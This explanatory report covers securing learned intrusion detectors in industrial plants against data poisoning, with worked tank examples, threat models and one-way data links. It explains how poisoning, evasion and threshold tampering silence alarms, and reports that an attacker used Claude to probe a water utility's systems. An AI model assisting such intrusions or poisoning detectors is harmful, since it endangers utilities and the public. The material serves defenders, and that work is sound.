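# Securing machine-learning intrusion detectors in industrial control systems against data poisoning

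## How a learned detector works in an industrial plant, and what poisoning does to it

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of computers, controllers, sensors and actuators that runs a physical process such as water treatment, power generation or a production line. Plants increasingly add an intrusion detector that learns normal operation from past records and raises an alarm when sensor readings or network traffic depart from it. Detectors are trained this way because normal operation is easy to record and examples of attacks are scarce. However, anyone who can change the records can change what the detector treats as normal. Data poisoning means altering the data a model trains on so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. In a plant, the attacker usually wants the detector to accept one particular attack as normal operation.

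NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute, describes older control systems as isolated, with proprietary protocols and specialised hardware. Newer ones run on standard computers and network protocols, with much less separation from the outside world. The incidents it warns of include unauthorised changes to alarm thresholds, and false information sent to operators to disguise other changes. Exposed equipment is slow to replace because devices stay in service for decades. *Towards Selecting Threat Appropriate Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* (Lenz, Weidmann and Henze, 2026) gives this as a reason why plants adopted security measures they can retrofit, such as intrusion detection.

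### The parts of a plant

The examples from here on use a small fictional plant with one tank. The tank has a floor of 10 square metres and walls 3 metres high, so each cubic metre of water raises the level by 10 centimetres. Water flows in at a steady 6 cubic metres an hour. A sensor measures the water level, and two flow meters measure the inflow and outflow. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and controls actuators in a loop, starts a pump when the level reaches 2 metres and stops it at 1 metre. The pump removes 12 cubic metres an hour. The level therefore rises by 1 centimetre a minute when the pump is off and falls at the same rate when it is on.

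A supervisory computer, called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), sits above the PLC and has a screen for the operator. A historian, the server that stores past measurements, records every reading once a minute. Engineers commonly sort such equipment into the levels of the Purdue model. The table follows the version in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies.

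| Purdue level | What sits there | In the example plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Level sensor, two flow meters, pump |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | One PLC |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA computers, operator screens | One SCADA computer and its screen |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians, production management systems | Historian, detector |
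| 4 and 5: enterprise | Business computers and networks | Office network |

Learned detectors can run at several of these levels. CISA's examples range from small pre-trained models inside PLCs to analysis of exported plant data on the business network. In the example plant, the detector starts out on a server beside the historian. The route its data take matters more than its location. A reading passes from the sensor to the PLC, then to the supervisory computer, the historian, and finally the detector. If the level sensor reports 1.2 metres, the detector receives 1.2 metres, even if the tank's actual level is different.

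### Watching the network and watching the process

A detector's telemetry is the readings, actuator states and network traffic that reach it. Some detectors learn the timing of network traffic, for example how many milliseconds normally pass between two packets from the same PLC. Others learn how the physical process behaves. In the tank, the hourly change in level equals inflow minus outflow, divided by the cross-sectional area of 10 square metres.

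Lenz and colleagues compared two detectors of each kind on recordings from a water-distribution testbed, scoring them by a version of recall (the share of attack activity that a detector catches, from 0 to 1). On denial of service, where the attacker floods the network, a packet-timing detector scored 0.87 and the better process detector scored 0.55. On attacks that blocked operators' view of the plant, the same two detectors scored 0.12 and 0.77. But when the attacker manipulated what operators saw, the timing detector scored 0.64 and beat one of the two process detectors, which scored 0.53. The results come from one dataset with three attack scenarios, and recall doesn't account for false alarms, but they suggest that a plant needs both kinds of detector.

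Most research on poisoning ICS detectors concerns those that monitor the industrial process, so the mechanism described below is for that type. A network detector that learns normal timings from recorded traffic depends on those recordings in the same way.

### From readings to an alarm

The common design is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a smaller set of numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimize the squared difference between the real and rebuilt readings, summed over many sequences of normal operation. The compressed form is too small to represent every possible combination of readings, so it retains the patterns that normal sequences share. In the tank, one such pattern is that the level rises while the pump is off. According to *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product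 Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), autoencoders can capture non-linear relations between sensors that simpler linear methods often miss.

In operation the network receives the latest sequence of readings and rebuilds it. A normal sequence comes back almost unchanged. A sequence that breaks the learned pattern comes back distorted, and the distortion is the signal. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, describe the usual rule for turning it into an alarm. Write xⱼ(t) for the reading of signal j at time t, and x̂ⱼ(t) for its reconstruction. The residual at time t is the largest error across all signals:

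r(t) = maxⱼ | x̂ⱼ(t) − xⱼ(t) |

With a detection window of K readings and a detection threshold τ, the detector raises an alarm when

min { r(t−K+1), …, r(t) } > τ

The alarm goes off only if every residual in the window exceeds the threshold. The network can rebuild a longer sequence than this window, such as the last hour of readings when the window covers only the last three.

Suppose the tank level is 1.80 metres with the pump off, and an attacker makes the level sensor report a constant 1.20 metres. At that reading the PLC doesn't start the pump, and the tank will overflow in two hours. The detector rescales each signal so that its full span runs from 0 to 1. The level sensor's span is 3 metres, so an error of 0.30 metres counts as 0.10. Let τ be 0.10 and K be 3. The reconstructions below are invented for the example.

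| Minute | Reported level | Reconstructed level | Level error, rescaled | Largest error on the other signals | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 m | 1.62 m | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 1.20 m | 1.71 m | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 1.20 m | 1.56 m | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

The smallest of the three residuals is 0.12, which exceeds 0.10, so the alarm sounds in the third minute. If the third reconstruction had been 1.44 metres, its residual would have been 0.08 and the detector would not have raised an alarm, even with a residual of 0.17 in the same window. The rule is meant to keep brief spikes from alerting the operator, but it delays alarms somewhat and lets a single small residual suppress the alarm for the whole window.

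The threshold also leaves a blind band of errors too small to trigger an alarm on their own. In the example plant, these are level errors of less than 30 centimetres, or 3 cubic metres of water. Engineers would like to narrow that band but usually have no attacks to tune against, so they set the threshold from normal data. In *PhaseNet++* (2026) it is the 99th percentile of the scores on a validation set, a stretch of normal operation held back from training, so about one validation window in a hundred scores above it. In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2021), Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai mostly used a threshold of 0.2 on signals rescaled to a span of 1, but found that a quarter of that, 0.05, caused no false alarms on their test data.

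Some networks predict the next reading instead of rebuilding the current ones, and some add up residuals over time before comparing them with a threshold. In *PIA* (2026), a language-model agent reads a description of the plant and writes the detection program, which brings in physical knowledge that a purely statistical model lacks. The agent's tools still estimate false alarms from a recording of normal operation, which the method assumes contains no attacks.

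### The SWaT testbed

Much of the evidence about these detectors comes from one installation. iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* describes a scaled-down but working treatment plant in Singapore, commissioned in 2015, that cleans about 19 litres of water a minute in six stages. The plant has PLCs, a SCADA workstation and a historian, on a network organised by Purdue levels. Its first stage is much like the fictional plant, with an inflow meter, a pump and a tank with a level sensor.

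The dataset that most researchers use dates from December 2015. Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017), in *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, ran the plant continuously for eleven days, seven normal and four with attacks. They logged 51 sensors and actuators once a second. In one attack, they switched off the first tank's pump and held the tank's reported level at 700 millimetres for twelve minutes to try to make the tank overflow. The readings took nearly two hours to settle. Goh and colleagues count 36 attacks, but iTrust's dataset page lists 41, and other papers use one or the other.

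*Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) still ranks SWaT among the most widely used benchmarks for ICS security. The dataset has the advantage of real water and real controllers, but its seven days of normal operation include no change of season and little wear. The plant also started with empty tanks, which took five to six hours to fill, so even the normal data include a start-up that a working plant would rarely repeat. Later recordings include 105 hours of attack-free operation in December 2023.

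### Why plants retrain their detectors

Suppose the pump in the example plant wears, so that it removes 11 cubic metres an hour instead of 12. Lowering the tank's level from 2 metres to 1 metre now takes 120 minutes instead of 100. The old model predicts a faster fall, so its residuals grow even though nobody has attacked the plant. Gradual, legitimate change that makes an old model less accurate is called concept drift.

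Drift can set in quickly. Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, removed every attack from the last four days of the SWaT recording and compared what remained with the first seven days. A sensor measuring the water's conductivity stayed within its earlier range only briefly. They dropped the chemical sensors and kept the flows, levels, pumps and valves, which drifted less. That works in an experiment, but in a water plant it would leave the water's chemistry unmonitored. *DAICS* (2020) reports the same kind of shift in SWaT, with false alarms as the result. Over longer periods, drift can make a detector useless. Kravchik and colleagues cite a comparison of two recordings made on one testbed at different times, in which the older detector no longer worked until it was retrained.

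When a factory switches products, readings that were anomalous an hour earlier may suddenly become normal. The wide variation of one production mode can also mask an attack in another. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends a separate mechanism to detect abrupt changes, suspend anomaly decisions and start retraining on data from the new regime.

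Retraining is ordinary maintenance. PETRAS's *Machine Learning-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, a deployment guideline for industry, advises regular model updates and, where feasible, online training on fresh data from the field. Some designs update the model without human involvement. In *Real-Time Adaptive Anomaly Detection in Industrial IoT Environments* (2026), the system treats a steadily rising anomaly rate as a sign of drift, then collects new data and adjusts the model. A long attack can also raise the anomaly rate, so the rate alone is not enough to distinguish an attack from drift.

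### How retraining lets poison in

Retraining needs fresh examples of normal operation, and the obvious way to select them is to keep the readings that raised no alarm in the detector itself. Kravchik and colleagues assume this filter in their experiments. It constrains the attacker, because a sudden large falsification triggers an alarm and never reaches the training data, but small falsifications get through. In the example plant, a false level that produces an error of 20 centimetres lies inside the blind band, so the historian's record of it passes as normal. A model trained on enough such records reconstructs the false level more closely, and the residual for that falsification shrinks. A somewhat larger falsification may then fit under the same threshold. Because each model helps select the training data for the next, the attacker may be able to repeat this process with each retraining.

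The attacker faces three obstacles. The false readings must always stay below the threshold. The retrained model must not start raising alarms on genuine operation, which would draw attention. The PLC also acts on the false readings, so the process itself changes, sometimes in ways that expose the manipulation. Kravchik and colleagues showed that such poisoning can still work.

A plant that retrains by hand from historian exports is exposed in a different way. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, point to archives with unlabelled attack periods, labels that don't line up with the readings, and stored values that someone has altered. A detector trained only on normal data is vulnerable because it has no examples of known attacks to compare with a mislabelled record, so anything that enters the training data broadens what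 it treats as normal. In their experiments, Ozbek and colleagues kept the validation data used to set the threshold clean, which they concede may be optimistic. If the same bad records also reach that data, they can raise the threshold too.

### Poisoning, evasion and tampering

An attacker can also stop the detector from raising alarms without poisoning its training data, and these other attacks call for different defences. NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by what the attacker controls and when. In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data. In evasion, which happens after training, the attacker shapes the input so that an unaltered model misses the attack. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the model and its parameters directly, which in a plant would include overwriting the stored model file.

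In the overflow example, the alarm went off because the smallest residual, 0.12, exceeded the threshold of 0.10. An attacker can evade the detector by falsifying more signals so that the readings agree with one another and the residuals fall. A poisoning attacker alters the training data beforehand, so that the network reconstructs a value near 1.20 metres. Someone with access to the detector's server can replace the network's weights, or can raise the threshold to 0.15, which silences the alarm without interfering with the network's learning.

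Researchers have studied evasion of ICS detectors much more than poisoning, and they disagree about how hard evasion is. Zizzo and colleagues hid 23 of the 24 attacks that their detector had caught, falsifying on average about 3 of 12 monitored sensors. Kravchik and colleagues argue that it is difficult to cause serious physical damage while evading a neural-network detector, and they give this as a motive for poisoning. Much of the disagreement seems to come from different assumptions about the attacker's position. Zizzo and colleagues let the attacker alter the data on its way to the detector, independently of what the PLC received. Kravchik and colleagues allow only a corrupted sensor, which sends the same false value to the PLC and the detector, so any attempt to deceive the detector also affects how the PLC controls the pump. Protecting the path between the PLC and the detector limits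 the attacker to corrupting sensors, which makes evasion harder.

Recovery also depends on the type of attack. An evasion leaves the detector unchanged, so it is no better at catching the same trick again. After tampering, the operator can restore the detector from a clean saved copy of the model and its settings, provided the attacker has lost access. After poisoning, the operator has to find a model or data from before the falsification began, because retraining on the same archive may well reproduce the fault.

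## Listing everything that can change what the detector learns

A threat model is a written account of what an attacker could alter, from where, and with what result. Plant operators should write one before choosing controls, because each control protects only part of what the detector depends on. For example, a digital signature on the model file does not keep false records out of the historian, and an attacker could still raise the detection threshold when the historian is locked down.

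The simplest method is to list every item that shapes the detector's behaviour and, beside each one, the people, accounts and devices that can change it. Suppose the example plant has two operators who share the shifts, a process engineer who also looks after the detector, and an administrator who runs the servers. The outside firm that installed the control system, called the integrator, can still log in remotely.

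### What an attacker could alter

More devices can change live telemetry than any other input, because every device from the level sensor to the historian can alter what the detector receives. Passwords do little to protect the sensor itself. Kravchik and colleagues point out that an attacker can replace it, reprogram it, influence it from outside or send false data over its cable.

The historian stores the same readings. The supervisory computer writes to it all day, and the administrator's account can edit or delete its records. When the process engineer exports three months of records for retraining, the export leaves a second copy on the engineer's computer. Anyone who can alter that copy can poison the next model without changing anything in the historian.

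The engineer uses labels and event logs to choose which records to leave out of training. If an operator logs that the level sensor was faulty from 14:00 to 16:00, the engineer excludes those two hours. Deleting the entry, or moving it to the evening, puts them back without altering any measurements. Both operators can write to the log, and so can anyone at the shared control-room computer.

Ozbek and colleagues contaminated the training data of eleven detectors, at levels from 1% to 10% of the clean data. Attack records passed off as normal did the most damage, while random noise added to stored normal readings had comparatively little effect. They tested only one size of noise, and it was untargeted, so the result doesn't show that careful edits to the historian would be harmless. It does suggest protecting the event log as closely as the measurements.

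Preprocessing code turns raw records into training examples by aligning timestamps, dropping faulty rows and rescaling each signal. In the example plant it is a script on the engineer's computer, and a damaging change to it can look trivial. The script divides level errors by the sensor's span of 3 metres. Suppose someone changes the span to 6 metres, and the plant retrains the model but keeps the old threshold of 0.10. If the new model reconstructs the same levels as before, the three errors in the overflow example (42, 51 and 36 centimetres) become 0.07, 0.085 and 0.06. None exceeds the threshold, so the detector raises no alarm.

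The process engineer and the integrator can change the threshold on the detector's settings page. Operators can add suppression rules, which mute a particular alarm for a while, usually during maintenance. The list should also include the length of the detection window. If someone raises it from 3 readings to 180, the alarm sounds only after three hours of continuously large residuals, but the tank overflows after two hours.

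Some detectors also have a learning mode, in which they treat everything they observe as normal. The engineer and the integrator both need to be able to turn it on after a legitimate change to the plant. While it is on, an attacker does not have to keep false readings below the threshold.

The administrator, the retraining program and any backup software that can restore files can all change the model file. The retraining schedule is usually one line in a configuration file. Even reading it helps an attacker, because, as Kravchik and colleagues note, an attacker who doesn't know the schedule has to inject the false data several times. Changing the schedule may help more. If retraining stops, the model goes stale and produces more false alarms, which gives the plant a reason to raise the alarm threshold.

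Vendor updates come last because they can replace most of the other software items at once, including the preprocessing code, the default thresholds and sometimes the model. The engineer usually installs them without being able to inspect them.

### What each attacker can reach

An attacker who controls one field sensor can write directly only to live telemetry, but the false readings then pass into the historian and from there into the next model. Adding a second sensor to measure the same level is a limited defence. Kravchik and colleagues argue that redundant sensors protect against faults, but that an attacker can corrupt them all because they share a location, protection and commonly a supply chain.

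An attacker on the control network can alter readings between the PLC and the historian, so that the detector learns from false values while the pump still works from true ones. Tools for writing to controllers over the network are already in circulation. In the NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), five US agencies describe scripts that can read and write a Siemens PLC's memory, configuration data and control program. The scripts are disguised as legitimate monitoring tools, so a plant can't assume that a connection is harmless because it appears to come from its own detector.

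Someone who controls the historian can rewrite months of records in an afternoon. If the plant screens readings for alarms only when they first arrive, it will miss these changes because they are made later.

An engineering workstation is the computer from which staff program the PLCs. In the example plant it also holds the exported training data, the preprocessing script and a saved login for the detector, so an intruder there can reach nearly everything on the list. Attackers may not need a plant's workstation to reach its PLCs. In the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), seven agencies describe attackers who ran the manufacturers' programming software on rented servers, connected to PLCs that were open to the internet, and copied the project files, which hold a controller's program and settings.

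ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026), a summary of research by the security group Unit 42, adds that this traffic resembles an engineer's normal session. If a plant retrained its network detector during such an intrusion, the detector could learn to treat the intruder's sessions as normal.

An attacker who controls the detector's host, the server it runs on, can change the threshold, turn learning on or off, and alter the schedule and the model file. The PLC is still a separate target, but in the example plant the same administrator account controls both the detector and the historian.

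Insiders start with legitimate access. An operator can leave an incident out of the log, and the process engineer can change almost everything, which is why changes need a second person's approval. A supplier can reach the plant through an update or the integrator's remote login. The NSA and its partners warn that owners who depend on integrators may not realise their systems are exposed.

### Routes and controls in the example plant

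| Route | Control that closes it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The level sensor reports false values | None fully; comparing level with inflow and outflow narrows it | Falsifying a flow meter to match, or staying inside the blind band |
| An intruder alters readings between PLC and historian | A separate copy of the readings, taken close to the PLC and sent one way to the detector | False values from the sensor or from the PLC itself |
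| An intruder edits historian records or the exported file | A tamper-evident copy made on arrival, and training only from that copy | Records that were false when they arrived |
| Someone deletes or moves an entry in the event log | An append-only log, checked against maintenance orders | Attacks and faults that nobody noticed |
| Someone changes the preprocessing script | Reviewed, signed code and a test on known records | Mistakes that the reviewer also misses |
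| Someone raises the threshold, lengthens the window or mutes an alarm | A second approval, an expiry date on every mute, and a daily comparison with the approved settings | Two people who agree to a bad change |
| Someone switches on learning mode | A second approval, a time limit and a notice on the operator's screen | An attack already under way during an approved learning period |
| An intruder replaces the model file | A signature check whenever the detector loads a model | A poisoned model that the plant itself signed |
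| An intruder starts, delays or times a retraining | Restricted access to the schedule, and tests before any new model goes into use | Slow falsification spread over several retrainings |
| A vendor update brings altered code or a new model | A signature check and a trial on the plant's own recordings | A compromise at the vendor before signing, if the trial misses its effect |
| An intruder uses the integrator's remote login | Access off by default, opened for each job with an individual account | A compromised laptop during an approved job |

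Access control can't close the first route, because the sensor is authorised to send readings. Checking those readings against the plant's physics makes the attack harder. If the pump is off and the level sensor is stuck at 1.20 metres, after half an hour its reading differs by 30 centimetres from the level calculated from the flow meters. To pass the check, the attacker must also falsify the inflow meter, and a sudden drop to zero inflow would look odd in a plant with a steady supply.

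Several entries in the last column have that same weakness. A one-way link transmits a false reading as accurately as a true one, and a tamper-evident archive preserves it.

### No public case of a poisoned industrial detector

No public report describes an attacker poisoning the learned detector of a working industrial plant. Researchers have shown such attacks only on testbed recordings and simulated processes. *Updates* (2025), from MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, grades a technique as "feasible" if it works in a research setting, "demonstrated" if it works in a realistic exercise, and "realized" once a real attacker has used it in an incident. On that scale, the published evidence rates poisoning of industrial detectors as "feasible".

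At least one poisoning incident has been recorded outside industry. PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, a copy of a MITRE case record, describes an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Researchers at the security company McAfee traced it to many near-equivalent samples that someone had submitted to a virus-sharing platform within a short time. How often such incidents happen is unknown. The security vendor Vectra AI looked for an incidence figure in analyst and survey sources for its *Data poisoning* and found none.

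The lack of recorded poisoning attacks is weak evidence of safety, since a successful poisoning raises no alarm and a plant that discards its old models cannot compare them with the new one. A less worrying explanation is that attackers have had easier options. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos on a pattern of attacks against small utilities with internet-exposed controllers and default passwords. An attacker who can log in to the PLC has little reason to spend months poisoning its detector.

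### Attackers already falsify readings and disable alarms

The separate parts of such an attack are well documented. Stuxnet, the malware discovered in 2010 that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, replayed recorded normal readings to the operators. In 2017, attackers installed the Triton malware on safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant.

The FBI and its partners found something similar in ordinary American facilities in 2026. The attackers modified or deleted control logic and manipulated the data on operators' displays. Their changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so systems could become unsafe without warning the operators. At one site they kept the logic that the process needed to run and added instructions that overrode its safe operating limits. Whether a learned detector would have caught this depends on where the false values entered. The historian would still hold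 true readings if the attackers altered only the screen, but if they altered the values in the PLC, the detector would receive the same false values as the operator.

Less capable groups also target alarms. Daily Security Review's *TwoNet Hacktivists Breach Decoy Water Treatment Plant* reports that intruders disabled logging and alarms on the operator interface of a fake plant researchers had set up to observe attackers. The intruders didn't try to get deeper into the host or network.

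The largest recent wave of attacks hit American water utilities in July 2026. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* describes most of the activity as attempted reconnaissance and access, with no significant disruption to water service. CPO Magazine reports pressure loss and flooding at some utilities, and attackers who changed passwords to lock operators out. Both accounts can be true, because a utility can lose pressure in places and still supply most customers. In NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, said he couldn't recall so many simultaneous targets with operational impact, and that some victims were outside the water sector.

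Even an attacker who isn't targeting the detector can corrupt its training data. Cybersecurity Dive reports that two New Jersey utilities temporarily lost remote monitoring in July and switched to manual operation. If the example plant ran by hand for two days and later retrained the detector on that month's data, the detector would learn to accept the gaps and unusual pump timings unless someone had labelled them.

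### What AI has changed for the attacker

AI has so far mostly reduced the time and expertise that an attack on a plant requires. The best-described case is an intrusion at a water utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico in January 2026. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment and was using Anthropic's Claude to explore the utility's office network. Claude found a server linking the office to the control systems, identified it as important, researched the vendor's documentation and tried many passwords. The attempts failed, and Dragos saw no sign that the attacker got into the control systems.

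Dragos concluded that the models brought no new industrial attack techniques, and that nobody had yet observed AI compromising infrastructure autonomously. It based that judgement on models from the start of the year. By August, the NSA and its partners described attackers using AI to write and rapidly improve scripts for Siemens PLCs. The agencies called this an active threat and said that AI had dramatically cut the expertise and time needed. They think the attackers are mainly studying their targets and preparing for later disruption.

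Other reporting supports this, with less detail about plants. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) covers a report that Claude could help develop attack strategies against PLCs of the kind water utilities use. In *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026), a security consultant says studying a rare system takes "$3 and three minutes with an LLM". Most of the experts quoted there sell security services, so the figure is better read as an illustration than a measurement.

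On 5 December the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns that had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Its advice emphasized online applications, cloud services and systems that customers or suppliers can reach, so the warning contains little information about controllers.

Easier access to expertise matters for poisoning because the attack requires a lot of knowledge. Kravchik and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the detector's learning algorithm and its settings, arguing that state-sponsored groups commonly attack industrial systems. AI may help weaker groups get that knowledge, particularly once they have copied a plant's project files. They would still need to keep supplying false readings until the plant retrains the detector, perhaps several times. Some groups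 are that patient. According to ThreatRoundup's summary, one group built its infrastructure over 18 months and has held one server since January 2024.

The example plant should therefore start with the routes that attackers already use, such as exposed controllers, default passwords and the integrator's permanent login. The settings and alarm rules come next, because attackers already disable alarms and raising a threshold takes seconds. Slow poisoning through the level sensor is probably the least likely route today, but the plant should also start defending against it early, because it can't collect trustworthy records from before an attack once the attack has begun.

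## Separating the detector from the control network

As the example plant is currently set up, an intruder who takes over the engineering workstation also gains control of the detector. The plant can prevent this by dividing its equipment into two zones. The monitored zone contains everything the detector monitors, from the sensors and the PLC up to the historian and the engineering workstation. The detector zone contains the detector, its settings and its models, on a separate network with its own computers and accounts.

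The detector needs readings from the control network, so the plant can't isolate the two completely. Story and den Besten (2026), in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, cite the Biba integrity model, under which a trusted system is safe from a less trusted one as long as it receives no information from it. A detector can't meet that condition, but the plant can block all replies from the detector to the control network. Logins and most file transfers need messages in both directions, so without replies an intruder in the control network can't open a session on the detector or find out whether an attempt worked. The intruder can still send malformed traffic, which may exploit a flaw in the software that receives it. False readings from a sensor or PLC also reach the detector unchanged.

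### Getting the data out

| Method | Path back into the monitored zone | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored switch port | Possible on some switches | Low, if the switch supports it | Loses or retimes packets when busy |
| Passive network tap | None, if the tap can't transmit | One device for each cable | Misses traffic on other cables |
| Data diode | None | From about $70 in parts to over $100,000 | Can't request lost data again |
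| Replicated historian in a buffer network | Depends on the link that copies the records | A second server and its upkeep | Copies records that were already false |
| Data pushed outward by software | Replies, unless the protocol is one-way | Low | A changed firewall rule opens a path |

A mirrored port, or SPAN port, is a spare switch port set to receive a copy of passing traffic, which the detector reads. Control Engineering's *Choosing between TAP and SPAN ports for an ICS security solution* warns that these ports can duplicate packets, change the time between them and let traffic flow back into the network. Mirrored ports also lose packets under load. Garland Technology, which sells taps, cites an outside test in which a mirrored port dropped up to 8% of packets, though the testers had deliberately saturated the link.

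Even small losses can affect a detector that learns packet timings. If the PLC sends a packet every 100 milliseconds and the port drops one, the detector records a gap of 200 milliseconds. If this happens throughout the training period, the detector learns that such gaps are normal. Anyone who can log in to the switch can also turn off the copying. Industrial Cyber's *Evaluating network TAPs vs. SPAN in OT, critical infrastructure environments* describes one-way taps that plants can add behind a mirrored port. These block traffic back into the switch, but they can't restore packets the switch has already dropped.

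A passive network tap sits in a cable and copies the traffic in both directions. According to OT Security Notes (2026), a set of teaching notes, the plant's traffic continues even if the tap loses power. Installing a tap requires briefly unplugging the cable. The plant should choose a model that can't inject traffic.

At a Hawaiian Electric power plant, a machine-learning detector called MANA received all its traffic through a one-way tap. ESTCP, the US Defense Department programme behind the trial, reports that MANA detected every test attack, from reconnaissance to denial of service, and caused no delays or errors in the control system. ESTCP's summary does not include a false-alarm rate, so the trial supports the use of the tap more strongly than it supports the detector's accuracy.

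A data diode is hardware that physically restricts data to one direction. A firewall can enforce the same restriction, but it does so in software, which an intruder may be able to alter. Story and den Besten built a diode from two converters that turn network signals into light. An optical fibre runs from the transmitter of the first converter to the receiver of the second, and tape covers the second converter's transmitter. A splitter returns some of the light to the first converter, which would otherwise detect no working link and would not transmit.

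The parts cost about $70. Traditional commercial diodes often cost more than $100,000 per connection, according to ESTCP. Newer products are priced in between. ESTCP tested one, made by Fend, on building control systems. It handled several common industrial protocols, but ESTCP warns that some projects would exceed its bandwidth and others would need extra equipment to convert their data.

A diode passes data in only one direction, so the receiver can't request a lost packet again. Ordinary network connections can't cross a diode because they depend on acknowledgements from the receiver. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) describes software that repackages the data for the crossing and can add error correction, which is extra data the receiver uses to reconstruct what is missing.

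In Story and den Besten's tests, 99.99% of packet losses occurred because the receiving program couldn't keep up, and the losses often came in clusters. A basic transfer program, netcat, completed only 93.89% of its transfers, while two others became reliable once configured properly. The example plant records four values a minute, which is unlikely to strain any receiver, but a full copy of its network traffic might. The sender cannot detect losses, so the plant should number every record and have the detector count them. The plant should also send a regular "still running" signal, and an alarm should sound if the signal stops, because an intruder can always stop the feed.

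A buffer network, often called a demilitarised zone, sits between two networks so that neither connects directly to the other. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published in 2026 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) with seven partner agencies, describes copying the plant's historian one way to a second historian in the buffer network, where other systems can query it. This gives the detector convenient access to months of records. But at one reading a minute, the copy is useless for learning packet timings, and it includes any value altered before it reached the first historian. Database replication can also copy later edits and deletions, so the plant should set the second historian to keep every version it receives.

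The cheapest method is to run a program in the monitored zone that sends data out. CISA encourages this for AI systems because nothing outside needs standing access to the control network. However, most outgoing connections also carry replies, which someone who controlled the receiving end could use to attack the sending program. A protocol that needs no acknowledgements, such as UDP, avoids this if a firewall drops all return traffic. This works much like a data diode until someone changes the firewall's rules or exploits a flaw in it. NIST suggests making the rules for outgoing traffic as strict as those for incoming traffic, which many plants don't do.

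For the example plant, a reasonable choice is a tap on the PLC's network cable with a low-cost diode behind it. On the far side of the diode, a small computer decodes the traffic and checks that each record consists of a time, a level between 0 and 3 metres, two flows and a pump state. The historian can send its own records through a second diode. If the level recorded for 10:15 differs between the tap and the historian, something changed the value on its way to the historian.

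Alarms also need their own route, such as a cable from the detector zone to a separate screen in the control room. An intruder on the supervisory computer could hide any alarm that appears only there, and sending alarms to that computer would require a connection back into the monitored zone.

### Accounts, hosts and clocks that the zones still share

A diode helps little if the same password works on both sides and an intruder finds another way in, such as through the office network. NIST notes that control systems may use shared credentials. Many organisations also run a directory service, a central server that checks passwords for all their computers. If the detector relies on the plant's directory, whoever controls that server can create an account with full rights over the detector. The detector would also need a two-way connection to the directory, which bypasses the diode.

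The detector zone should therefore have its own accounts. In a small plant the same administrator will probably hold both the plant and detector accounts, but a separate password and a hardware login key still stop an intruder who has stolen only the plant password. NCSC advises managing a system only from a device that staff trust at least as much as the system itself. The engineering workstation does not meet this standard, so the engineer needs another computer to manage the detector.

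Virtualisation lets one physical machine run several virtual computers. If the historian and the detector share a machine, anyone who controls its management software can alter both, even if they are on separate networks. Backup software often has permission to overwrite files on every server, so an intruder could also use it to restore an altered model without logging in to the detector. The detector therefore needs its own physical machine and backups. NIST recommends several layers of backup, with recent local copies for quick repairs and secure copies for recovering from a major incident.

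Supplier access is another way around the diode. NCSC gives the example of a contractor who connects to a flat network (one with no internal barriers) to service a single device and can then reach all the others. It recommends routing such connections through a gateway in the buffer network and enabling access only when needed. The detector's vendor may also want remote access. CISA advises routing new connections of this kind through the plant's existing gateway to limit the number of entry points. But if the control system's integrator uses the same gateway, an intruder who controls it can reach both the detector's zone and the control network. A second gateway or in-person visits would keep the two zones separate, but would cost more.

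An intruder who changes a clock can cause faulty data to be used for training. Suppose the intruder sets the supervisory computer's clock two hours slow, and an operator uses it to log a faulty level sensor from 14:00 to 16:00. The PLC, which has the correct time, has stamped those readings 16:00 to 18:00. The engineer then discards two hours of good data and trains the detector on the faulty readings. Computers usually get the time from a server on the network, so the detector zone also needs its own time source, such as a satellite receiver. The computer receiving the plant's records can then add its own timestamp to each one, and a sudden difference between the two timestamps shows that a clock has changed.

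### When the traffic attacks the detector

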